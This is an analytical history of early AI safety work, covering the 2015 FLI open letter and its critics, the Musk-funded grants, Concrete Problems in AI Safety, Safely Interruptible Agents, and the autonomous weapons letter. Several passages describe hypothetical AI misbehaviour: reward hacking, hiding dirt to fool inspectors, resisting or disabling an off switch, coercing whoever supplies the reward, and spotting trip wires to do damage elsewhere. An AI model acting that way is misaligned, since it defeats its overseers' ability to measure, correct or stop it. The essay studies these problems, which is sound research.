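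MIRI's *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines* (2015) reproduces Russell's reply to Brooks and others. Russell was worried about machines that make very good decisions in pursuit of the wrong objective, not about "spooky emergent consciousness". A system whose objective depends on only some of the variables it can adjust will often set the others to extreme values. If people care about one of those, the result may be terrible. Russell compared this to the story of King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for.

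A self-driving car told to reach the airport as fast as possible has only arrival time in its objective. Passenger comfort and pedestrian safety both get in the way of speed, so the car sacrifices them. A better optimiser would find more opportunities to do this, so the harm should grow with ability. This reasoning depends on a conflict between the objective and what it omits. Without one, disturbing the things people care about would not help the system meet its objective.

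Machines would not need an instinct for self-preservation either. Russell expected a capable system to protect itself and gather resources "not for their own sake, but to succeed in its assigned task". This is a good reply to Brooks, Searle and LeCun because it doesn't depend on malice or consciousness. Etzioni's objection is stronger, since Russell's reasoning applies to systems that select actions and much less to programs that only answer questions. But designers decide which kind to build, and companies were already working on cars designed to drive themselves.

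Ng is best known for objecting that it was too early to work on the problem. In the interview he compared preventing evil AI with combating overpopulation on Mars, which might become a pressing problem in hundreds of years. He repeated the comparison in *Chief Scientist at Baidu, Andrew Ng, Explains if Artificial Intelligence Is A Threat To Humanity*, adding, "We haven't even landed on the planet yet!" Brooks thought that human-like AI would most likely take centuries and that worrying about evil machines was an immense waste of time.

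Brooks's confidence is hard to reconcile with his own evidence. He cited a study by Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala of 95 predictions of human-level AI, in which the experts' forecasts looked no different from anyone else's. He concluded that everybody was guessing, but still guessed that human-level AI was centuries away. Sotala commented that the study was a reason to doubt predictions of both early and late arrival. MIRI added that if human-level AI were 200 years away and a safe version 250, an early start on safety would still matter a good deal. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark recalled that in 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford had dismissed nuclear energy as "moonshine", less than a day before Leo Szilard thought of the chain reaction. This example is weak evidence, since other scientists have called something impossible and been right.

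They also compared the research to home insurance. A householder pays a modest premium although the house will probably never burn down, and likewise the probability of human-level AI need only be more than negligible to justify modest spending. But an insurer pays out if the house burns, whereas research done too early may turn out to be useless. The value of the research is the probability that such systems arrive, times the amount by which it lowers the chance of disaster if they do, times the size of the loss. If, hypothetically, that probability is one in ten and the reduction is one in a hundred, the research lowers the overall chance of disaster by one in a thousand, which is worth a great deal if the disaster is human extinction. The stronger part of Ng's objection was that the research might achieve nothing and so be worth nothing: "I don't know how to productively work on that."

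The list of topics is the best answer to Andrew Ng. For the long term, Russell and colleagues suggested inverse reinforcement learning, in which a program watches what somebody does and infers what that person wants, and one of the papers they cited for it was by Ng and Stuart Russell, from 2000. Other topics on the list support Ng's case better. The work on Gödel's theorem concerned agents that reason by formal proof, and the companies that built the most capable systems of the following decade did not build them that way.

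The research could be useful without being a job for AI researchers in general. Selman thought a few people could study runaway self-improvement, much as theoretical physicists might calculate the effects of a cosmic cataclysm. Russell wanted safety to be part of what AI researchers mean by a system that works. He pointed out that civil engineers do not treat safe bridges as a separate subject, because staying up is part of what they mean by a bridge. The comparison clarifies the norm he wanted, but an AI product can please its buyer while harming somebody else, whereas a collapsed bridge is useless to whoever paid for it. Civil engineers also answer to building codes and inspectors, and AI researchers had no equivalent in 2015.

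### Two signatories with doubts

Dietterich and Horvitz were the second and third names on the letter. On 26 January, two weeks after its release, they wrote *Benefits and Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (2015) for the Computing Community Consortium's blog, remarking that new technologies naturally generate new anxieties. They set out their position more fully that October in *Communications of the ACM*, a magazine for computer scientists.

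In *Rise of Concerns About AI*, Dietterich and Horvitz (2015) wrote that an intelligence explosion "runs counter to our current understandings" of the limits that computational complexity places on learning and reasoning. For some problems, the work grows exponentially with size. If a problem with *n* variables takes 2ⁿ steps, a computer a thousand times faster can handle only about ten more variables in the same time. A machine that had made itself much more powerful might therefore still be little better at finding the next improvement. This gives reason to doubt an intelligence explosion but doesn't rule one out, since approximate solutions are often good enough. Dietterich and Horvitz also noted that nobody had explored the possibility in depth with formal methods, and that self-design might still produce "significant jumps in competencies".

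Dietterich and Horvitz wanted colleagues to concentrate on five nearer risks: programming errors, cyberattacks, systems that carry out instructions too literally, confusion when control passes between people and machines, and the effects of automation on jobs and wealth. Their example of a system that is too literal is a car that races to the airport at 125 miles an hour. In a video that accompanied the article, Dietterich added the case of a medical system whose patient has a disease nobody has seen before. The five risks correspond closely, in order, to verification, security, validity, control and economics in the research priorities. They also observed that a system with access to financial markets or large weapons could be dangerous without being particularly intelligent. This qualifies the claim that harm grows with ability, because harm also depends on what people connect the system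 to.

Some people who signed the letter were not frightened of superintelligence, including Dietterich, Horvitz, Selman and Etzioni. Dietterich and Horvitz judged the risk very small and remote, but they still thought computer scientists must keep investigating the loss of control "via any pathway", and they called for deeper study of superintelligence.

Horvitz's panel had reached much the same view in 2009, doubting an intelligence explosion while supporting some research, so his signature is not evidence that he had changed his mind. But the advice to researchers had changed. The 2009 subgroup had recommended that they reassure the public, while Horvitz and Dietterich now told them to take "a leadership role" in addressing the concerns and to keep up a two-way conversation with the public.

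### The press

Several news outlets reported the letter as a warning about AI. That same week, Popular Science's *An Open Letter To Everyone Tricked Into Fearing Artificial Intelligence* (2015) attacked CNET and BBC News for presenting it as a call to protect humanity from machines and rein in research. The writer, who found the letter "pretty bloodless", complained that neither outlet had quoted anyone who helped produce it, and that journalists kept repeating remarks by Musk and Hawking, who were not AI researchers.

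Some of the people behind the letter were unhappy as well. Selman told the magazine that it was meant to calm the hysteria and draw attention to nearer problems, such as a mortgage company's software breaking privacy law by digging too deeply into an applicant's data. He said an AI takeover was "not that big of a worry for us". Krakovna was alarmed that reporters had written almost exclusively about superintelligence, when FLI had wanted to show that AI researchers were responsible people trying to build beneficial machines. In May, in Krakovna (2015), *What AI Researchers Say About Risks from AI*, she was still complaining about the media's relentless interest in Musk, Hawking and Bill Gates.

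They were right about the headlines, since nobody had pledged to rein in anything. But Musk and Hawking had signed the letter, CSER had named both in its announcement, and the attached document had a long section on systems that might escape human control. Days later Musk promised $10 million for research through FLI and spoke of scenarios in which civilisation does not recover. Popular Science added an update conceding that it had underplayed FLI's interest in superintelligence. Selman and Musk had signed the same four paragraphs for nearly opposite reasons, and a journalist on a short deadline could hardly have known which of them to believe. Even *Communications of the ACM*, a magazine for computer scientists, illustrated Dietterich and Horvitz's sober article with the camera eye of HAL, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*.

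### Was the letter too broad to mean anything?

Nobody would sign a letter in favour of unreliable and harmful AI, so readers can learn very little about the signatories from their endorsement of this one. They could also each understand "beneficial" in their own way. On this view, FLI collected thousands of signatures by avoiding every question on which the signatories disagreed.

The letter was more or less meant to be uncontroversial. Tegmark wanted common ground between people who feared superintelligence and people like Etzioni who felt that the press was maligning their field. Dietterich, Horvitz, Selman and LeCun would presumably not have signed a letter about extinction, and the remaining signatories would have been roughly the people AI researchers were already ignoring. The mix of signatories did more than the text to show researchers that the subject had become respectable. Still,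 not everyone found the message empty. Russell and colleagues reported that people had called their agenda and the concerns behind it "anti-AI", a description they vigorously contested.

The reply works for the weak norm that colleagues should not look down on someone who studies safety, but not for the stronger norm that every AI researcher ought to attend to the effects of her work. People can enforce a norm only if they can tell when somebody has broken it, and it is hard to think of anything a researcher could have done in 2015 that would clearly have gone against the letter. She could sign it and spend the rest of her career on techniques neutral with respect to purpose. The drafters eventually stated the stronger norm in the *AI Magazine* version of the research priorities, where they wrote that it is "the duty of AI researchers to ensure that the future impact is beneficial". That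 sentence is missing from the conclusion of the January version, and it appeared under only three names, while the letter had seven thousand signatures.

Brustein (2023), in *To Fear AI, or Not, That Is the Question*, looked back on the documents of 2015 as predominantly upbeat. FLI later abandoned its broad approach. In 2025 it published a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and strong public support for it. By 2026 the statement had 134,015 signatures, about twelve times as many as the 2015 letter. A specific demand can evidently attract many signatures, but in 2015 FLI needed those of a few dozen eminent researchers, several of whom thought the danger remote.

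## Safety as ordinary technical research: grants, joint papers and workshops

A doctoral student who read the open letter in January 2015 learned that Hinton, Bengio and LeCun approved of research on making AI reliable. To write a thesis on it, she still needed a problem small enough to finish in a few years, a method for attacking it, a supervisor with money to pay her, and a conference whose referees would recognise a result. A subject that offers all of these is normal research. Legitimacy only means that researchers don't lose respect for working on a subject. Mathematicians can work on the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture unproved since 1859, without losing respect, but a sensible supervisor doesn't set it as a thesis topic.

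Ng had complained that he did not know how to work productively on the danger of evil AI, and reassurance from eminent colleagues could not help him with that. To follow the norm, those colleagues would have to not only tolerate safety research but also referee safety papers on their merits, supervise students who wanted to write them, and fund the work.

### Musk's gift and the 37 grants

Musk had spoken in San Juan, and on 15 January CSER (2015) announced that he was giving $10 million for a research programme run by FLI and open to applicants worldwide. Most of the money was to go to technical work. *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial* (Kumar, 2015) reports that the agreement Musk saw in the open letter moved him to give: "Here are all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important."

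FLI offered $6 million in the first round and took its topics from the research priorities attached to the letter. GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015) reports more than 300 applications, requesting nearly $100 million in total, though FLI gives the number as "nearly 300". On 1 July 2015 FLI announced 37 winners, who would share about $7 million. (Its archive page, *2015 AI Safety Grant Program*, gives $6.5 million.) About one applicant in eight succeeded. The number of applications is weak evidence that researchers cared about safety, since academics apply for most of the money they are eligible for, but it did show that several hundred of them were willing to apply for funding labelled as safety research.

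MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute each already had about $1 million a year, according to GiveWell. The new grants, spread over three years, added roughly as much per year as those two budgets combined. Tegmark therefore exaggerated when he told an interviewer, in an article carried by Carrier Management (2015), that all earlier investment had gone into making AI more intelligent and none into managing it wisely.

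Bostrom received a fifth of the money, $1.5 million, for a centre that Oxford and Cambridge would run jointly. The University of Oxford (2015), in *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research*, expected the grant to make his institute the largest in the world working on the long-term prospect of machines smarter than people. Most other grants were small. A study of how to keep weapons under "meaningful human control" received $136,000, according to the Oxford Martin School's *Musk aims to save world from evil AI*. Moshe Vardi, one of the letter's signatories, received $69,000 for a meeting in Washington on AI and the future of work. AI Impacts, a project that tries to forecast when machines will match people, received $49,310. Grace (2015), in *New funding for AI Impacts*, calculated that this and $8,700 from Bostrom's institute would pay one part-time researcher until September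 2016.

The Future of Life Institute's *$11M AI safety research program launched* summarises the technical projects, which ranged from programming tools to superintelligence. Dietterich proposed to study "unknown unknowns", the things a system's designers have not anticipated. His programs would detect unexpected changes in the world, ask people for help, and rule out unsafe actions before looking for the most useful one. Owain Evans wanted to infer what people value from what they choose. The usual algorithms assume that people choose perfectly, so a program that observed a man putting off his tax return until the last night might infer that he preferred to do it then. Evans planned to include procrastination and other weaknesses in his model of how people choose.

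Another team worked on program synthesis, in which a computer writes a program from a few examples of what the user wants. Existing tools were so literal that one might return just "a" when asked for a word starting with "a". Benja Fallenstein of MIRI planned toy models of agents that would let their programmers correct them.

Vincent Conitzer also won a grant, to build a system that could make plausible moral judgments. He had held money from FLI for about two years when the stranger's question about the intelligence explosion startled him in 2017. Evidently, a researcher could take part in the programme without regarding superintelligence as a normal topic of conversation.

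### Why Open Philanthropy joined, and what it thought of the results

The additional money came from Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker then closely tied to GiveWell, which evaluates charities. Musk's gift required FLI to spend $2 million in each of three years, which was nearly impossible if it funded any one-year or two-year projects. FLI also had more good proposals than money. Open Philanthropy's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015) explains that the funder added $1,186,000 because this was the first call for proposals that explicitly sought mainstream academics to work on the risks of advanced AI, and the staff worried that strong applicants who were turned down would lose interest in the subject.

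They also argued that the open letter supported funding whether or not its signatories had thought about what they signed. If the signatories really thought loss of control worth researching, that was a reason to take the danger seriously. If they had signed without thinking about it, the people best placed to examine the danger were neglecting it, which was also a reason to spend money. The argument is coherent, because the first possibility bears on how large the danger is and the second on how few people are working on it. But because both possibilities favoured funding, the letter did little to test the case for it.

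Deep learning was somewhat under-represented among the round's winners. FLI had told finalists that proposals under $100,000 had a better chance, and it capped overheads, the share of a grant that a university keeps, at 15%. Some strong proposals from leading institutions dropped out between rounds. Open Philanthropy thought the small budgets might have been part of the reason, and that the loss of these proposals might explain the under-representation of deep learning. Two years later, its staff were still surprised that many projects cost only around $60,000 a year, less than they would expect one graduate student to cost.

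Open Philanthropy's *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017) contains the fullest assessment of the programme. FLI counted 43 peer-reviewed papers after a year and a half, a little over one per project. Open Philanthropy judged four projects especially likely to help the field grow, and nine more promising enough that it might have funded them itself. It thought eight others would probably have gone ahead in some form anyway. These were by people in the effective altruism movement, which tries to do the most good with limited money. Open Philanthropy had not studied the projects in depth and had little confidence in these judgments. It was also not a detached judge, because Daniel Dewey, one of the two people whose views the update reports, had helped FLI run the competition before joining Open Philanthropy's staff.

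Open Philanthropy also reported that an official at the National Science Foundation, which pays for much of the basic research in American universities, contacted Russell, partly because of the open letter. Russell then argued for putting language like FLI's into one of the foundation's calls for proposals. This may matter more for normal research than the programme's papers do, because many professors plan their careers around National Science Foundation funding, while few can rely on a single gift from a billionaire.

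### Concrete Problems in AI Safety

In June 2016 six researchers posted *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which gave students a starting point for research on safety. They were Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Dan Mané of Google Brain, one of Google's AI laboratories; Jacob Steinhardt of Stanford; Paul Christiano of Berkeley; and John Schulman of OpenAI. They defined an accident as unintended and harmful behaviour that results from the poor design of an AI system. They described five ways an accident can happen and illustrated each with an imaginary office-cleaning robot.

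**Side effects.** A robot moving a box across a room knocks over a vase in its way, because its reward depends only on the box. Its designers could penalise breaking vases, but the room contains sockets, walls and countless other things that the robot might damage. They might instead penalise the robot according to how much the room differs from its starting state, but the robot would then have reason to undo changes that people made. It would be better to compare the room with how it would have been if the robot had done nothing, but doing nothing is not always safe, for example when the robot is halfway through carrying a heavy box.

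Another idea is to penalise the robot's power over its surroundings. Empowerment, an existing metric, measures in bits how precisely an agent can control what happens next. A button that cuts off electricity to a million homes gives the robot only one bit of empowerment, since the robot can either press it or not.

**Reward hacking.** A robot that earns reward for seeing no mess can shut its eyes, and one that earns reward for each mess it cleans can make more messes to clean, like the vacuum cleaner in Russell and Norvig's textbook. If designers notice that a robot uses a lot of bleach when it does a good job, and reward it for using bleach, it may pour the bleach down the drain. Economists know this as Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure when people use it as a target. Amodei and colleagues suggested, among other remedies, leaving a few deliberate loopholes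 as trip wires, so that engineers could stop a robot that exploited one.

**Scalable oversight.** The robot should throw away sweet wrappers and keep mobile phones, but nobody has time to check everything it puts in the bin. It must learn from occasional careful inspections and from signs that are easier to check, such as visible dirt. If it hides dirt under the rug, a room with no visible dirt may still fail a careful inspection, so a robot that learned to satisfy the inspector would have reason not to hide dirt. A simple first experiment would have a program learn to balance a pole on a cart while seeing its reward in only a random tenth of its attempts, and measure how much more slowly it learned.

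**Safe exploration.** The robot has to experiment with its mop, but it should not put a wet mop in an electrical socket. Engineers often list such disasters in advance and program the machine to avoid them. For instance, they can program a robot helicopter to climb whenever it gets too close to the ground. This works when the list is short, but a program running a power grid could go wrong in too many ways to list. Researchers had already studied this problem more than the other four. Amodei and colleagues discussed letting the robot make its mistakes in simulation, or only where it could recover from them.

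**Distributional shift** occurs when a system meets different conditions in use than in training. A robot trained in factories may use harsh chemicals in an office, or wash a pet with soap because it has never seen one before, and it may be quite confident that it is doing well. Statisticians can partly correct for the shift by giving each training example the weight *p\*(x)/p₀(x)*, where *p₀(x)* is the probability of input *x* in training and *p\*(x)* is its probability in use. Situations more common in the office than in the factory then count for more. This method assumes that the right response to a given input is the same in both places, which the training data cannot confirm. The estimates also become very unreliable when the two places differ a lot, and weighting cannot help with situations that never occurred in training, such as meeting a pet.

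Amodei and colleagues ran no experiments and called many of their ideas preliminary, but they described experiments that a student could start at once. To study side effects, the student could program a simple room with a block for the agent to move and vases rearranged each time, then test whether the agent learned to avoid the vases without being told to. The experiment would produce a score and would be a reasonable first project for a doctorate.

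"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" cited Bostrom but left out superintelligence, arguing that "one need not invoke these extreme scenarios to productively discuss accidents" and that doing so can lead to speculation without precision. It predicted that its five problems would grow more important as AI became more capable.

The paper's authors came from Google, OpenAI and two universities, but they were a close-knit group, and half of them were already involved in the effort to make safety a field. Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, had sat on FLI's review panel and advised Open Philanthropy. Steinhardt also advised Open Philanthropy, and he and Christiano each had a grant from FLI's round. Fields usually begin with a few people who know each other, so this isn't much of an objection to the paper as normal research, but the list of employers is poor evidence of broad interest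 among AI researchers or of what Google or Stanford thought.

### A robot that does not learn to avoid the off switch

The same month, *Safely Interruptible Agents*, by Laurent Orseau of DeepMind and Stuart Armstrong of the Future of Humanity Institute, proved theorems about one narrow problem. Armstrong also listed MIRI as an affiliation. According to the Future of Humanity Institute, they presented the paper in New York at UAI 2016, an established conference on reasoning under uncertainty, whose referees had thus accepted work on the outsiders' concerns.

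"Safely Interruptible Agents" (2016) gives the example of a warehouse robot that can stay inside and sort boxes, for a reward of 0.6, or go outside and carry boxes in, for a reward of 1. It rains half the time, and if the robot is outside when it rains, somebody has to shut it down and carry it indoors, so it gets no reward. The designers don't consider these interruptions part of the task, but the robot treats them as if they were. It learns that going outside yields an average reward of about 0.5, so it stays inside to sort boxes. An agent with more options might learn to disable its off switch.

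Orseau and Armstrong call an agent safely interruptible if, however often people have interrupted it, it ends up behaving as if nobody would ever interrupt it again. Whether it does so can depend on one detail of how it learns. Q-learning and Sarsa are two standard algorithms that keep a table *Q* of how good each action is in each situation. After every step, they revise the entry for the action just taken towards a new estimate:

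- Q-learning: reward + γ × the value of the *best* action available next
- Sarsa: reward + γ × the value of the action the agent *actually takes* next

Here γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less, and this example ignores it for simplicity. Once the robot has gone outside, Q-learning values its position by the best action available, carrying a box, so going out scores 1 and beats sorting. Sarsa averages over the next actions, half of which are forced shutdowns worth nothing, so going out scores 0.5 and the robot stays in. Q-learning is therefore already safely interruptible, while Sarsa needs a simple change to become so.

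The proof for Q-learning requires that the environment be finite, that the robot be able to get from any situation to any other, and that it keep trying every action. Frequent interruptions could stop it from trying every action, so early in training the robot must sometimes ignore the button, and it comes to obey with near certainty only in the long run. The proof guarantees only the eventual result of learning, not the robot's behavior at any particular time. Orseau and Armstrong also assume that the designers have given the robot the correct reward, which Amodei and colleagues thought designers would get wrong.

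### The first workshops

A workshop at a machine learning conference is usually a day of talks on one subject, held alongside the main programme. Researchers can present unfinished work, and students can meet the people who will later review their papers. FLI's money supported a workshop that Steinhardt organised at the 2016 International Conference on Machine Learning, which, like NIPS, is one of the main conferences in machine learning. Open Philanthropy thought the workshop had helped build the field of AI safety, though Steinhardt was one of its advisers.

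FLI also reported that its grantees had organised or taken part in 87 workshops. This figure is hard to use because giving one talk at a workshop counts as much as organising one. FLI also paid for meetings outside machine learning, including a series by the Hastings Center, a bioethics institute, to bring together engineers, lawyers and ethicists who were working on similar questions without knowing of each other.

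### Did the engineering language change the subject?

Much of what researchers described in 2016 was already in Bostrom's book and MIRI's reports. Amodei and colleagues presented reward hacking as a generalisation of "wireheading", the older term for an agent that seizes control of its own reward signal. Their robot ignores a vase, and Russell's self-driving car ignores pedestrians on the way to the airport, because neither machine's objective mentions them. Yudkowsky's *Interruptibility* (2017) described Orseau and Armstrong's problem as one part of corrigibility, seen from within machine learning.

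Researchers seem to have kept writing about the alarming possibilities that Bostrom had raised, but in terms that a referee would accept. Amodei and colleagues wrote that if a person supplies the reward, an agent has an incentive to coerce or harm that person, and that a capable enough agent might recognize a trip wire, avoid it and do damage elsewhere. Orseau and Armstrong addressed the fear that a superintelligent agent would resist being shut down. As a counterexample, they described an ideal learner, too powerful for any real computer to run, that people could still interrupt safely.

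But the standard for a solution had changed. Bostrom had argued that people might get only one attempt at controlling a superintelligent machine. In the experiments that Amodei and colleagues proposed, a researcher could try again after an agent broke a simulated vase. A method could succeed in these experiments and still fail on a machine that recognises the test. Amodei and colleagues also left out problems that were not ready for experiments. One of these, which MIRI was studying with its FLI grant, was how to find what a machine's goals refer to inside the machine's own model of the world.

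The rewording in *Concrete Problems* changed the subject as well as its presentation. The paper kept the same ways a system can go wrong, but gave much less attention to a system that might outwit its makers, and to the idea that they would have only one chance to get it right. A researcher certain that superintelligence will never exist would have little use for a theorem about an ideal learner, but he would still want a robot that doesn't wash the cat, and nearly everything in *Concrete Problems* would interest him. Progress on the paper's five problems is good evidence about the safety of ordinary machines and much weaker evidence about superintelligent ones.

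This may still have been the right choice. No one could run experiments on a superintelligence, and MIRI's grant proposal defended simple models by pointing to Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, who in 1903 worked out how a multistage rocket could reach space, long before anyone could launch one. A greater danger for the new field was that researchers would just relabel their existing work as safety research. By 2017 Open Philanthropy had become more worried about proposals that mentioned safety but described work the applicants would have done anyway. Once any research subject has money and venues, people can enter it without caring about the original question, so a count of safety papers does not measure how many researchers were concerned about safety.

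### A larger field

Both funding and institutions have grown since. In a later round, Open Philanthropy recommended $15.7 million just for alignment research (work on making AI systems pursue the goals that people intend) that used deep learning systems, more than twice what FLI awarded in 2015. Deep learning, which the first round had largely missed, now had its own programme, and the recipients included researchers at Princeton, Stanford, Cornell and Toronto. Volunteers ran FLI in 2015, but in 2026 its website listed a full-time staff of more than 35.

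*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) still introduces AI safety with the five problems and the cleaning robot. It also cites a 2022 survey by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, which extends the field to monitoring AI systems and to their effects on the wider systems around them.

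## Refusing to build weapons: the open letter of July 2015

An engineer could follow every recommendation in the research priorities and still build a machine that hunts people. The weapon would be robust if she proved that its software met the specification, made it hard to hack and fitted an off switch. A norm of refusal differs from norms about how to do research because it requires researchers to avoid a particular use of AI, however well the system works.

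On 28 July 2015, at the IJCAI conference in Buenos Aires, Stuart Russell and Toby Walsh, a professor of AI at the University of New South Wales, announced an open letter on autonomous weapons. The letter was Russell's idea, according to GBH's *Researchers warn against autonomous weapons arms race* (2015), and FLI hosted it. The signatories asked for "a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control". They defined autonomous weapons as those that "select and engage targets without human intervention", such as armed quadcopters that search for and kill people who meet certain criteria.

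The open letter's proposed ban on offensive autonomous weapons did not cover defensive weapons, cruise missiles, or drones whose remote pilots make all the targeting decisions. The signatories did not object to military AI in general, which they thought could make battlefields safer, especially for civilians, without new tools for killing.

Tegmark, co-founder of the Future of Life Institute (FLI), counted over 1,700 AI and robotics researchers and over 11,000 other signatories by the next day in *Open letter on AI weapons* (2015). Stop Killer Robots (2015), the coalition that campaigns for a ban, reported a later FLI count of 2,981 researchers among 20,171 signatories, or about one in seven. The signatories included Hassabis, Rossi and two former presidents of AAAI, Barbara Grosz and Martha Pollack. *Activism by the AI Community* (Belfield, 2020) put the number of researchers at 4,500. The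 counter on FLI's *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2015) has since reached 34,378, but it doesn't separate researchers from everyone else.

### From feasible weapons to an arms race

The signatories' first premise was that armies could deploy such weapons "within years, not decades". Ganascia, Tessier and Powers, two computer scientists and a philosopher, doubted this in *On the Autonomy and Threat of "Killer Robots"* (2018). They asked how a machine would tell friend from enemy in a war where fighters wear no uniform. They argued that if people cannot tell from photographs which children are soldiers and which are playing at war, no program will learn to from the same photographs. They thought such problems might delay the weapons indefinitely.

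This is a good argument that autonomous weapons would break the laws of war, but an army willing to break those laws could deploy the weapons anyway. By November 2026, according to WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*, activists were reporting that drones able to strike on their own had been used in a few conflict zones, though not widely. If the activists are right, the signatories judged the timing better than their critics did.

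The second premise was that autonomous weapons, unlike nuclear ones, need no costly or rare materials, so every significant military power could mass-produce them. They would become "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow", after the cheap Soviet rifle that armies and insurgents use worldwide. The third premise was that an arms race was "virtually inevitable" if any major power pushed ahead. The weapons would then reach the black market, and through it terrorists, dictators and warlords bent on ethnic cleansing.

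Ganascia and colleagues found the second and third premises plausible separately but not together. They reasoned that if only great powers could afford to develop the weapons, poor countries and terrorists would not get them soon, just as the nuclear arms race left few countries with the bomb. But even if a program costs a fortune to develop, anyone who obtains it can copy it for almost nothing. Ganascia and colleagues partly conceded this when they observed that civilian information technology was now ahead of the military kind.

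### Chemists, biologists and AI researchers

To give researchers a reason to refuse weapons work, the signatories compared AI with other sciences. Most chemists and biologists, they wrote, have no interest in building chemical or biological weapons, and most AI researchers have no interest in building AI weapons. They added that AI researchers do not want others to "tarnish their field" and provoke a public backlash that would deprive society of AI's benefits. This appeal to self-interest makes refusal more than a matter of private conscience, because if one laboratory's weapons can damage everybody's reputation, everybody has a reason to disapprove of that laboratory.

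The history is less flattering to scientists. German and French chemists developed mustard gas and phosgene during the First World War, as Ganascia and colleagues pointed out, and public horror at the results led to the ban. Physicists, many of them eminent, worked in the nuclear weapons laboratories. These examples do not refute the signatories' claim, which was only that scientists had "broadly supported" the treaties. But the chemists' norm developed after people had seen what gas did, while AI researchers were trying to establish theirs before anyone had seen what autonomous weapons would do.

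Blinding lasers are a closer precedent. Walsh noted in *We should not dismiss the dangers of killer robots so quickly* (The Conversation) that China and the United States had both developed these lasers before a UN ban took effect in 1998, and that no army was using them. But governments probably gave up little of military value under that ban, and autonomous weapons offer them much more.

AI researchers also have more trouble than chemists knowing what they are helping to make. A chemist who makes mustard gas can hardly mistake it for something else, but a program that recognises pedestrians for a self-driving car may also recognise them for a drone. Chemistry has had similar cases, such as Zyklon B, which began as a pesticide and was used by the Nazis for mass murder. A norm of refusal can discourage researchers from accepting contracts from an arms company, but it does little to prevent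 the company from using methods they have published.

### Would a ban work, and would it save lives?

A ban on autonomous weapons would be hard to verify. Inspectors can count missiles, but a software update may be enough to make a human-piloted quadcopter autonomous. The problem is worse if, as the signatories argued, one major power's programme is enough to start an arms race. A ban would then have to bind all the major powers, and each would have to trust the others' software.

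Jai Galliott, a robotics researcher who had once supported the campaign against such weapons, thought UN bans were virtually useless. *Why we should welcome 'killer robots', not ban them* (Galliott, 2015) called the letter "misguided and perhaps even reckless". Walsh replied that countries have destroyed 46 million anti-personnel mines since the treaty against them. He argued that stigma has limited the use of mines, cluster munitions and chemical weapons, even where governments have broken such treaties or refused to join.

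Stigma is a partial answer because it works without inspectors, but outsiders still have to be able to recognise a violation. Doctors can identify gas injuries, but they can't tell from a bullet wound whether the drone that fired was autonomous or remotely piloted. In *Will killer robots be the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow?*, Simpson, a philosopher and former Royal Marine, preferred regulation to a ban. Regulators would have the same difficulty, since they would also need to know what the software does.

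Other critics thought a ban might cost lives. The roboticist Ronald Arkin had argued that robot soldiers could behave more ethically than human ones, because they would stay calm and obey the laws of war. The journalist Evan Ackerman, quoted in Gizmodo, asked whether armed robots might cause fewer casualties on both sides. He thought nobody could prevent such robots from existing, so he wanted engineers to make them ethical. Ganascia and colleagues, who were also critical of the letter, were sceptical of Arkin's argument. The laws of war require soldiers to distinguish civilians from fighters and to keep their response in proportion to the attack, and there is no obvious way to turn either principle into criteria a program could apply.

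The signatories mentioned that machines might reduce casualties for their owner but also make it easier to go to war, then turned to the arms race. This was reasonable, because Arkin's claim is about a well-made weapon used by a law-abiding army, while theirs was about who else would have it some years later, and both could be true. But if Arkin is right, some civilians would die in the meantime because of a ban, and the signatories did not weigh those deaths.

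### Two test cases for "autonomous"

The Phalanx is a rapid-firing gun that defends warships against incoming missiles. In automatic mode it finds, tracks and shoots at them by itself, because a sailor would be too slow. It is an autonomous weapon by the letter's definition, and Galliott cited it as proof that armed forces already had what the signatories wanted to ban. Walsh answered that the Phalanx is defensive and that the signatories had "nothing against defensive weapons".

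The exemption therefore depends on the word "offensive", which describes a weapon's purpose rather than how it works. A ship can carry a Phalanx on its way to bombard a coast. Walsh's own example is more awkward. To show that robots can already kill without human intervention, he cited a Samsung sentry gun on the border between the two Koreas. In automatic mode, he wrote, it will kill people up to four kilometres away unless they clearly raise their hands in surrender. Because the gun guards a border, a ban on offensive weapons would arguably spare it, although it is much closer than the Phalanx to what most people find horrifying.

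The International Committee of the Red Cross has since proposed a better rule. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026) reports that the committee wants states to prohibit autonomous weapons that directly target people or behave unpredictably, and to restrict the rest. Under this rule, a navy could keep the Phalanx, subject to limits, but the sentry gun's automatic mode would be banned.

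A soldier can launch a drone without steering it. If she picks out a particular tank on a screen and the drone flies itself there, a person has selected the target, and the drone is no more autonomous than a cruise missile. If she sends it into a valley to attack any tank it finds, the drone selects the target. As Ganascia and colleagues describe the change, soldiers used to aim at a particular object, and now somebody writes a rule in advance that the target must match. The letter's definition works for both cases. It works poorly for a third, in which the soldier picks a tank, jamming cuts the radio link, and the drone loses the tank behind some trees and attacks the most similar vehicle nearby.

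The signatories had shortened a definition from a 2012 US Department of Defense directive. The original covers weapons that, "once activated", can select and engage targets without *further* human intervention, even if an operator can override them. The omitted words matter to Galliott's claim that no robot really kills without human intervention, which is trivially true if switching the robot on counts as intervention.

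"Meaningful human control" is vaguer still. A commander who sends a drone over open sea for ten minutes, knowing that only enemy warships are there, has far more control over the outcome than one who sends it over a city for a week. Treaty drafters can set limits on time, area and type of target, but in 2015 a researcher deciding whether to take a job had no such limits to consult.

### KAIST and Project Maven

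The signatories addressed their demand to governments. They reported that most researchers had no interest in building weapons, but they did not promise to refuse such work themselves, and anyone already doing it for an arms company could leave the letter unsigned. Still, colleagues could tell when somebody was breaking the norm against building weapons, which gave it an advantage over the January letter's call for robust and beneficial AI.

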